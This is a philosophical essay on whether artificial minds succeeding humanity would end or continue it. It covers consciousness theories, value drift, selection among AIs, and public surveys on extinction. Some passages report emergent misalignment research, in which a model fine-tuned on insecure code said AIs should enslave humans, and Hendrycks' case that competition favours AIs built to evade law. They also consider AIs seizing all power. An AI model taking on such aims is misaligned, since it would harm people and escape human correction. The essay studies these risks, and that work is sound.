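Suppose humanity consists of 10 million people on an island, spread evenly across all ages, and everyone lives to exactly 100. Each year 100,000 people die, and until now 100,000 babies have replaced them. From this year on, the islanders raise conscious artificial minds instead. These minds join ordinary families, go to the same schools and learn the island's songs. After 50 years half the islanders are artificial, and after 100 years the last human dies.

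The accounts disagree about when humanity ends.

| What humanity is | When it ends on the island |
|---|---|
| A species, as Ghiselin and Hull understand it | Year 100 |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | By year 100, and probably somewhat earlier |
| Human capacities and achievements, whoever has them | Never, if the newcomers have them |
| Minds like ours, whatever they are made of (one option in Sauchelli) | Never |
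| Whoever we reach by steps that could be ratified (Mogensen's suggestion) | At the first step that fails, which might be in year 1 |
| A continuous civilisation (Parfit's idea, carried over) | Never, if each generation takes up enough from the one before |

The island always replaced 1% of its people every year, and nobody alive at the start of a century was still alive at the end of it. Only the replacements are different now, so the turnover cannot be what is troubling about this.

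Humanity on the island ends at a precise date, year 100, because no islander is partly human, but many human things disappear long before then. The last human birth is in year 0. By year 18 there are no human children, and by about year 50 the youngest woman is too old to have any. In year 99 there are still 100,000 humans, all aged 99. Someone who loves human childhood has something to regret by year 18, while someone who mainly loves the island's music may never have anything to regret.

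Gradually replacing people with artificial minds could end humanity. There may be no exact year in which it ends, even though the difference between the first year and the last is enormous. Supporters of the change might argue that replacing 1% of a population can never end humanity, so repeating it a hundred times can't either, but the same reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time. Supporters therefore have to point to something that lasts through the whole process, and the best candidate is culture.

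Culture would also change. If the islanders drop or alter 1% of what remains of their original culture each year, the share left after *t* years is 0.99^*t*, which is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after five. Human traditions drift too, and few English speakers today could follow a conversation from the year 1000. But people have kept returning to much the same subjects because of hunger, sex and ageing. Artificial minds might stop singing lullabies because none of them ever needed to be sung to sleep. If the drift rose to 5% a year, the island's culture would change about as much in one century as it would in five at 1%.

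The teaching would also become less direct. The human share of a newcomer's neighbours would fall from nine in ten in year 10 to one in ten in year 90, and by then the newcomer's parents may have learned the songs from other artificial minds. This need not break the tradition, since people today still learn Bach's fugues from teachers who never met him.

### What successors could inherit

Children usually inherit from their parents through genes, and artificial minds would have none of ours. But genes are not enough to carry on a civilisation, as Crocker's story of the kidnapped Calgarians showed, and adopted children often continue a family's way of life without sharing its genes. Danaher's artificial offspring would have to inherit from us as adopted children do.

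Upbringing might therefore matter more. Besides absorbing information, a child who grows up in a family argues with her parents and learns which of their habits embarrass them, and they change in response to her. The newcomers on the island have all this. An AI system that a company trained in a data centre and then copied a million times would have much less of it, even if it knew far more about human families.

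Institutions can outlast their founders. An artificial judge who followed a court's precedents, and sometimes overturned them for reasons that earlier judges would have understood, could be continuing that court's work. But machines that used our courts and parliaments only to control us would not become our heirs just by holding office in them.

Today's language models get most of what they inherit from us by learning to predict text that people wrote. Hull thought that scientific ideas also form lineages, which gives some support to calling this inheritance. *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages* draws the "rather unsettling" consequence that descent matters more than similarity in deciding whether two ideas are the same. If so, a machine's theorem that grew out of our mathematics could belong to our tradition even if no human could understand it, while a text identical to Euclid's that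 aliens wrote independently would not.

People have also inherited ideas through books. Averroes, who lived in twelfth-century Spain, read Aristotle in Arabic translation and shared neither his language nor his religion. He was still carrying on Aristotle's work, because he cared about the same questions and wanted to get the answers right. Training on human writing shows where a machine's abilities came from, but it doesn't show that the machine cares about anything. A machine that learned chemistry from our textbooks and used it to poison us would have inherited our chemistry in Hull's sense, but few people would find that consoling.

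### Apes and llamas

Nina Panickssery distinguishes gradual change from replacement. She could accept humanity improving very slowly, much as apes evolved into humans, if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. By contrast, she imagines apes raising llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. This is still replacement, however admirable the llamas are.

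The llamas differ from the apes' own descendants in several ways at once. They are unrelated to the apes, presumably learned little from them, and sterilised them, which is an injury even without bloodshed. If the apes had instead adopted young llamas, taught them everything they knew and freely decided to have fewer young of their own, the case would be close to the dwindling case, and it would be less clear that the apes had been wronged or that nothing of theirs continued. Panickssery would probably still object, since she compares her preference for her own kind to preferring her family to strangers with similar qualities.

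The evolution of humans does not quite meet her conditions either. No generation of apes endorsed becoming human, because none could have considered it. But humans did descend from apes, and there was no moment when one group replaced the other.

Panickssery also considers cases in which she might endorse successors who did not descend from her in the ordinary way. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and approve of it. She would perhaps accept uploading her family and letting them evolve very quickly inside a computer, if the simulation was faithful and every generation in it really lived. She values her children for themselves and not as a stage on the way to her grandchildren. So she does not always require successors to be biological, but she thinks such a simulation is unrealistic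 and quite unlike the AI systems that people are trying to build.

### Becoming posthuman or being displaced

Torres draws a similar distinction between transforming people and replacing them, but argued in October 2026 that both paths lead to the end of our species. Supporters of transformation want posthumans with enhanced bodies or minds uploaded to computers. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group because he has argued that we will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Others want autonomous AIs that would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

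Torres holds that successors would continue humanity if they came from changing our lineage and replace it if they started a new one. Whether uploads would continue humanity depends on what we are. If we are organisms, a computer copy no more continues our lineage than a mind that engineers write from scratch. On that view, only people who transformed themselves biologically would continue the lineage, and they might still belong to *Homo sapiens* if the lineage had not split. If we are minds, an upload might be the same person who went into the scanner. In the transformation case, our species could therefore end even though every person survived.

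Torres argues that both paths would end our species in two steps. People first create posthumans or become them, and the posthumans then replace whoever is left. Someone can want the first step without the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds coexistence implausible because, in a world run by posthumans, ordinary humans would be useless to the economy, science and politics, but would still use resources that the posthumans could put to purposes they thought better. Torres sees no reason why the posthumans would keep us around for long.

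Whether posthumans would make room for us depends on what they would be like. People look after parents who can no longer work, and spend a lot of money on giant pandas. But they have also wiped out many species unintentionally by taking their land, so Torres could be right even if the posthumans didn't hate us. If we thought the chance of their making room for us was only even, we would have a serious reason to object to the first step, even if everyone who took it did so freely and went on to live well.

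## Whether the successors' lives and values would be worth having

Even if artificial minds continued humanity in every sense that mattered, they might have no experiences, or might spend a billion years on something worthless. Few people would be glad to have such heirs.

### Nobody there to benefit

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a society with technology far more intricate than anything on Earth today but no conscious beings, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that erasing consciousness from the universe for ever might be a total loss. With luck, any mind clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But it may be that only a few useful ways of processing information involve consciousness, and our successors may use others.

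Scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes a process conscious, and their theories have different implications for machines.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | Could an artificial mind have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Specialised systems share information by broadcasting it to one another | Yes, if engineers build in such a workspace |
| Higher-order | A mind represents its own mental states | Yes, if it monitors itself in the right way |
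| Integrated information | The physical parts of a system affect one another as a tightly unified whole | Hardly at all on ordinary computers, but perhaps on different hardware |
| Biological views | Processes found in living bodies or brains | Probably not, unless it is something like artificial life |

According to integrated information theory, a perfect simulation of a woman's brain on an ordinary computer would talk just like her but feel almost nothing. If the theory is right, people who tried to become artificial minds by copying themselves into such computers would leave successors with almost no conscious experience, even though every copy would report that the procedure had gone well.

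In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed fourteen features that various theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so their list will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living body.

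Experiments on people have not settled which theory of consciousness to apply. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test in Nature of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, letters and objects. They mostly did not find the burst of activity that workspace theorists expected when an image disappeared, or the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

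In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity that represents a concept into language models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, named the concept about 20% of the time. A higher-order theorist may find this interesting because it suggests that the model has some access to its own states, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on hardware would not count it as evidence of consciousness.

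Nobody can yet test whether any of these machines feels anything. The science of consciousness relies on people's reports of their experiences, and a language model trained on millions of such reports can produce them whether or not it has experiences. Engineers could remove every mention of experience from the training text, and any reports of experience the model still produced would then be better evidence that it was conscious. But a model that produced no such reports might still be conscious. So we cannot measure the probability of consciousness used in the longtermist's break-even calculation.

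A minority of philosophers think welfare may not require experience. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some AI systems may have wellbeing without consciousness, partly because one leading theory holds that a life goes well when its owner's desires are satisfied. McMahan's holidaymaker gives this view some support, since the collapse of his life's work seems bad for him even though he never hears of it. But he was a conscious man who had cared about that work for years. If unfelt preferences mattered just as much, a galaxy of unconscious machines with plenty of the paperclips they wanted would be a great success, which is hard to believe.

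### Leaving out one value

Even conscious successors might want the wrong things. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he could not imagine, but he thinks we will get one only if their values descend from ours, and that otherwise the galaxy will be dull.

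Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values. A mind with nearly all our values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted our feelings but did not care what caused them might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A mind with every human value except concern for experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he is not sure that such a mind is possible.

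How much such an omission matters depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that lacks one ingredient but is otherwise perfect scores 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if its value is their product. Small shortfalls also compound in a product, so ten ingredients at 0.9 each give 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

Yudkowsky claims only that some ingredients of a good future are so essential that leaving out any one of them would empty it of value. Consciousness is a good candidate, because beauty and friendship seem to be worth little if nobody experiences them. Boredom is a weaker candidate. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would regard the endlessly repeated experience as a triumph, so the example is most persuasive to readers who already value variety.

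Yudkowsky argues that our kind of boredom is an accident of evolution, so even a very intelligent mind might not find repetition pointless. A diner who wanted nothing but the best meal would try different restaurants for a while, then order the same dish every night for the rest of her life, without making a mistake by her own standards.

Yudkowsky also answers people who consider it narrow-minded to impose human values on the future. He replies that welcoming strange minds is itself a value that only some humans hold, and that a machine that maximises paperclips would not share it. Anyone who hopes that our successors will improve on us needs a standard of improvement, which has to come from us. This is a good answer to the claim that any values will do, but the standard may not need to be as detailed as he thinks. Many kinds of mind could meet a standard that required only that our successors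 be conscious and enjoy their lives.

### Our own descendants drift too

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI values should fear their own great-grandchildren's values just as much. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most of these have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and inquiry so that they will fit into our world. Hanson expects AIs to pass these tendencies on when they help build better AIs.

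*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* argues that our descendants would not have shared our values anyway. Human cultures are very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. The paper predicts that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, a woman would live through a thousand years of cultural change between her twentieth and fortieth birthdays. The younger people around her might find her values as foreign as we find a medieval nun's, and they would have more power than she did.

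In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like the sweetener sucralose. They added that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so the AIs will probably not be joyful either. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that this reasoning would condemn any descendants whom training or selection had changed. He also doubted that joy is rare and that people will lose all influence over AIs early on. He thought people might go on rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest for a long time.

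Two readers of Hanson's essay discussed how predictable such tastes were. Falk Lieder thought the liking for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and anything similar enough can trigger them. Erich Grunewald agreed that this seems to work for simple cases like sucralose, but thought nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. His examples can also reassure us, since most people are glad that poetry appeared.

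But the people who are glad that values changed are the ones who ended up with the new values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that almost everyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce someone with different values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad too. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks would approve of us after careful thought. If Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong once someone explained why, then abolishing it served something he already cared about.

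Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with such changes. But if the Greeks would still be horrified after a full explanation, their example suggests only that we would be horrified by our own descendants. Carlsmith concludes that if the future would drift into worthlessness even without AI, that would be a reason to steer human values too, though he is uneasy about that much control.

Value drift in AIs would differ from ours in kind, and not just in speed, only if something kept human values within limits but not artificial ones. Our bodies may limit our values, because people in every culture, however strange, get hungry, fear pain, get bored and have babies who die unless somebody looks after them. A designer could remove boredom from an artificial mind by accident. But if artificial minds had to keep most of what matters to us in order to work at all, their drift would be more like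 ours.

It would also matter whether anyone could correct the drift. Human values usually change among people who still hold the old ones and can argue back. If one AI changed suddenly and took all the power, nobody could do that. Hanson considers such a sudden change implausible, but accepts that a single AI would be less likely than a world of many AIs to respect older humans' property. He expects a variety of AIs, suited to human social roles and bound by law. Carlsmith thinks this part of the argument moves too quickly, because a machine can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the physical power.

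### When a successor would be welcome

Alexander imagines a future in which humans and AIs live together peacefully until the AIs and some cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy. They remember us fondly, quarrel about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. They also make art, though it means no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. He could regard this future as basically fine, but would consider an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips a catastrophe.

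Besides consciousness, he hopes for several other things that separate the two stories. He would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. He says little about why, but friendship and argument both need at least two minds. He also wants them to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even the paperclip machine would study physics to make better paperclips, but if music is a side effect of how human brains happen to work, designers who ruthlessly optimised an AI for some goal might produce one without it.

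Some people hope to avoid the question by merging with the machines, as in the transformation case. Alexander does not expect this to happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any period in which cyborgs outperform AIs to be similarly short, and to end before people learn how to merge.

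Successors with all these qualities could still replace us in the wrong way. Alexander thinks that if an admirable alien civilisation sent a fleet to kill us and take the Earth, we should fight back, and that the plan itself would show the aliens were not as superior as they believed. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not happen by force. By this standard, the killing case fails however good the successors are, but the dwindling case could pass. He adds that AIs he would trust with the future will not appear by default.

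Carlsmith uses his list to judge AIs as possible successors, but he also wants people to meet them as fellow creatures. He admires the diver in the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, who visits a wild octopus day after day until she reaches out to touch his hand. But he also describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and in later years refused to carry bear spray. One of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Bears are fellow creatures, as Treadwell believed, but he was wrong to expect them to feel the same about him. AIs may be harder to judge than bears, because they will have learned to seem human and may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

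A machine that kills people might also be conscious, as human murderers and enemy soldiers are, though writers often describe the paperclip maximiser as if it had no inner life. Carlsmith thinks we may have to defend ourselves against a mind and still care what happens to it.

In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith applied Yudkowsky's argument to humans. If tiny differences in values matter so much, then the universe your best friend would build with unlimited power might be as worthless to you as one full of paperclips. People have found ways to live with such differences. If your neighbour spends her weekends listening to noise music in her backyard, you don't take over the yard to put it to better use, though you may intervene if she tortures someone there. Conscious machines could have a similar claim to be left alone without having any claim to what is ours. They would deserve this even if their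 values were not as good as ours, but a successor that inherited everything would need very good values.

### If the machines found the moral truth

Successors might not need to inherit our values if they could discover better ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why intelligence might not be enough for that. If a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

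Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this could be wrong only if three disputed claims were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover it, and that knowing it would compel such a mind to act on it. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out.

A superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might still kill us. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. Bostrom noted in 2014 that if this is the true morality, a superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains fall far short of that, so the machine would turn our atoms into hedonium too.

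If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but machines do not automatically obey it, their designers may be able to choose which values to give them. The designers would then face what Häggström calls a "momentous dilemma" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and our descendants and converting nearly everything else. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar bargain.

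Many readers will conclude that hedonistic utilitarianism must be false. Hedonium would presumably be conscious, but it might contain no individuals, curiosity or art, and it resembles the endlessly repeated experience Yudkowsky describes. The dilemma also depends on which morality is true, since one that gave people a right not to be killed would forbid converting them into hedonium. But we are not neutral judges of a theory that implies we should be replaced. Someone who gave each of Häggström's three claims an independent 50% chance, and hedonistic utilitarianism 10%, would have to put the chance of a superintelligence that was morally right to replace us at 1.25%.

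### What spreads and what is good

Successors with excellent values might not keep them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a population of uploaded or artificial minds that could copy themselves. Some would spend part of their resources on humour, play, art and conversation, while others would only work and make more copies. He feared that those that only worked and copied themselves would crowd out the rest, and that consciousness might disappear if other ways of organising a mind were more efficient.

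Suppose two such populations start at the same size. One puts all its resources into growth and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some on music and grows by 9%. After a century the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after a thousand years it is more than 9,000 times as large. The musical population is also far larger than it was at the start. It is in danger only when the two populations run short of room and start competing for the same energy.

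*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made a similar argument about AI companies. Natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expected AIs to meet all three conditions. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. This process can produce AIs that behave selfishly, even if nobody wants them to and the AIs have no selfish intentions. Selection could also act very quickly, because AIs could go through many generations in minutes.

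The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In a passage from *The Selfish Machine* that a reader quoted beneath Hanson's essay, he compares AIs to dogs, which became friendly because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from having puppies. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. This is a good reply while people keep that control, but it is less reassuring about succession, because no humans would be left to choose among AIs.

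In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive competition even if engineers learned to give AIs any values they chose. He compared consciousness to holidays, which an employer under enough pressure might cut to the minimum that keeps people working. One hopeful answer is that good minds can copy their rivals' strategies. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually use them for.

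That answer fails against what he calls locusts, minds that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would not, because each wants to use the galaxy for something. Those two could agree to slow down, but locusts would gain nothing they want from such an agreement. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed there was an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so that locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. If that is too optimistic, good minds might have to restrict competition everywhere, which would take an alarming amount of power.

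### Can designers choose?

Shiller assumed we could give artificial minds whatever traits we wanted. Research published in 2026 suggests that developers can shape AI systems a good deal, but often get traits they did not intend.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not told about. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. When the user in the examples instead asked for flawed code for a security class, the training did not have this effect. Since the code was the same, the model seems to have learned something about the character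 of whoever would write it.

Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), found a pattern of internal activity in AI models that tracked how closely a model was keeping to the helpful character its developers gave it. Models tended to drift from that character in conversations with distressed users or about their own nature. When the researchers limited the drift, models gave roughly half as many harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke such answers, with little effect on their abilities.

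These were fairly simple systems, and developers may get much better at this. But Shiller's designers would have to choose far subtler traits, such as the right amount of boredom, and the minds they made would have to pass those traits on when they designed minds of their own. Practising would also be harder to justify if the minds were conscious. A laboratory that wanted to be sure its successors valued friendship might first have to create thousands of conscious minds that did not, then alter or delete them. Carlsmith thinks people already treat AIs in training in ways that would be repugnant if done to humans.

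## Where the fear of extinction comes from and what people judge

Philosophers who write about extinction often rely on how they expect readers to react, for example with dismay at Scheffler's asteroid. Hiller called for experiments to check these guesses. But even if most people dread the end of humanity, that may be because they fear their own deaths. Their dread would then be poor evidence that extinction is a special loss.

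### Living on through other people

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and went on to study how people live with the threat of mass death. In *The Broken Connection* (1979) he argued that people need a sense of "symbolic immortality", a feeling that they belong to something that will continue after they die. He thought they could find it in five ways:

- through their children and, more loosely, their nation or species
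- through religious belief
- through their work and their influence on others
- through nature, which goes on without them
- through experiences so intense that time and death seem to disappear

Lifton thought nuclear weapons threatened most of these at once, since a large enough war might leave no descendants, no readers and a ruined landscape. On his view, a woman who learns that humanity will die out loses part of what helped her accept her own death, even if she will live to be ninety. Scheffler predicts much the same reaction, but he thinks it comes from her projects depending on humanity's survival to be worthwhile, while Lifton explains it by her need to cope with death.

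Lifton thought the fear of extinction was more than a form of the fear of one's own death. In his view, the sense of living on expresses a real connection with the people before and after us, and is not just a way of denying death.

### Reminders of death

The more suspicious view comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). They argued that people protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die by believing in a culture that will outlast them and feeling that they live up to its standards. The theory therefore predicts that people will defend their culture more strongly after being reminded of death.

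In a typical experiment, half the participants write about what will happen to their bodies when they die, and the other half about something like watching television. After a short distraction, everyone judges somebody who supports or offends their values. In a 1989 study, 22 judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had written about their own deaths set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments of this kind and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

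Larger tests have been much less encouraging. Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated a 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in total. American students wrote about death or television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Writing about death made no detectable difference to the ratings, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had used smaller samples than the plan required, and that the effect appeared when only laboratories with large enough samples that had followed the expert advice were counted. An effect that depends on such choices is a weak basis for explaining why people care about humanity's future.

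Even if the theory is true, it predicts only that people who think about death will defend whatever they already believe in, not that they will want humanity to last. A reminder of death might make a patriot more devoted to his country and Verdon more devoted to the spread of intelligence. Moravec's phrase "mind children" suggests that artificial successors could also offer a kind of symbolic immortality, so fear of death could lead one person to oppose succession and another to welcome it.

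### Telling the two concerns apart

Scheffler's infertility scenario can't show whether people are afraid for themselves or concerned about others, because everyone in it also loses the chance to live on through later people.

A better test would separate wanting to be remembered from wanting other people's lives to go well. For example, a composer might have to choose between two futures. In one, humanity flourishes for a million years, but a fire destroys her scores and everyone soon forgets her. In the other, humans die out and machines without experiences play her symphonies forever. She should prefer the second if she mainly wants some trace of herself to last, and the first if she cares about other people. I suspect most composers would prefer the first.

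Researchers could also change how much people fear death and see whether their concern about extinction changes too. In a similar experiment in 2003, Mark Dechesne and colleagues found that reminders of death no longer made people try to boost their self-esteem if they had first read an article supporting life after death. If concern for humanity is displaced fear of death, such an article should also make extinction seem less bad. If people are concerned for others instead, there is no reason to expect this effect, unless they think the afterlife will make up for the lives that others lose.

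Most people probably have both motives. A father may buy life insurance because a funeral has reminded him that he will die, but he buys it for his daughter's sake. His fear explains why he acted that week, but it doesn't show that his concern for her is fake.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about his two wars. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

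Parfit's smaller war killed 99% of people, but the researchers chose 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. With this change, someone who counts only deaths should think the first difference four times as great as the second, instead of 99 times.

The researchers randomly gave other participants one of four variations of the question. The first replaced people with zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the fourth added that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

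| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working against existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The British study had 1,251 participants, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. The fourth group had only 71 people, whom the researchers found mainly through the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can. Among the British and American public, every difference from the original version was statistically significant except the American result for sterility, so it is less certain that removing the deaths changes people's minds.

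Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think people respond mainly to the victims and forget about the future unless someone mentions it. But people who feared only for themselves would give the same answer, because their own chance of dying would rise from 0 to 80% in the first step and only from 80 to 100% in the second. So we can't tell from the majority's answer to the original question whether they were thinking of themselves or of others.

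The other versions are more informative. More people found extinction uniquely bad when it happened to zebras than when it happened to humans. Since no one hopes to live on through zebras, people seem to care about the survival of a species for reasons that have little to do with their own deaths. The promise of a good future also had a large effect, although happier descendants would not obviously do more to keep anyone's memory alive. Both results are easier to explain if people care about something besides themselves, but people can judge an outcome to be bad without fearing it.

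The sterility version comes closest to the peaceful case with no successor, and even there most people thought the first difference was greater. This doesn't refute Scheffler's conjecture, because he predicted how people would feel about their own projects. They could lose interest in those projects even if they thought it worse, overall, for the first 80% to become sterile than for the remaining 20%.

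It is harder to say why the good future persuaded so many people, because participants who read that version were also told that humanity would definitely recover and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The reminder about long-term consequences included neither claim. Some participants may have changed their minds because of the lost happiness, others because of the lost culture. Successors could supply the happiness and perhaps preserve the culture. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding a version in which everyone dies and conscious artificial minds then enjoy the very good future in our place.

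Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. That may be true, but Lenman and Finneron-Burns have thought carefully about extinction and don't accept his reasons.

### A bad outcome but not the first priority

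In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, and 7% in each said it would be good. In a Chinese sample, 70% said bad and 9% said good. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample chose neither. The samples were small, from 143 to 251 people, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction.

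Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, it would break our duty to protect future generations, and it would hurt the people who died. Most pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they thought even a painless extinction would be bad. The question did not mention successors, however, and some people who regretted the loss of progress might have answered differently if artificial minds were going to continue it.

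People also do not seem to weigh extinction as longtermists do. The median American put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In one experiment, researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants did not rank preventing extinction any higher against healthcare, education and other concerns. Training them to multiply probabilities by stakes did not raise its ranking either.

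The same gap appears in opinion about AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A terror management theorist could say that voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI were suppressing their fear. But if the theorist would also have explained widespread panic as fear of death, neither reaction is evidence for the theory.

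### Would people accept being replaced?

Most surveys about AI and extinction ask whether it will happen, which tells us little about whether people would mind having successors.

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. They could have been worried about being killed, about their children or about the loss of humanity. The first two worries are reasons to object to the killing case, but not necessarily to the dwindling case.

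The public seems reluctant to create possible successors. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found that in 2023, 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. 71% also agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. These answers are consistent, since someone who does not want a child can still think it wrong to mistreat one.

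Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports on a more recent poll that asked about hopeful visions instead of disasters. Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's ideas of an AI utopia desirable. But people can dislike a utopia for many reasons. Teslo also describes an Anthropic researcher who expects almost everyone to become permanently unemployable, and a voter could reject that future without having an opinion on conscious machines that outlive us.

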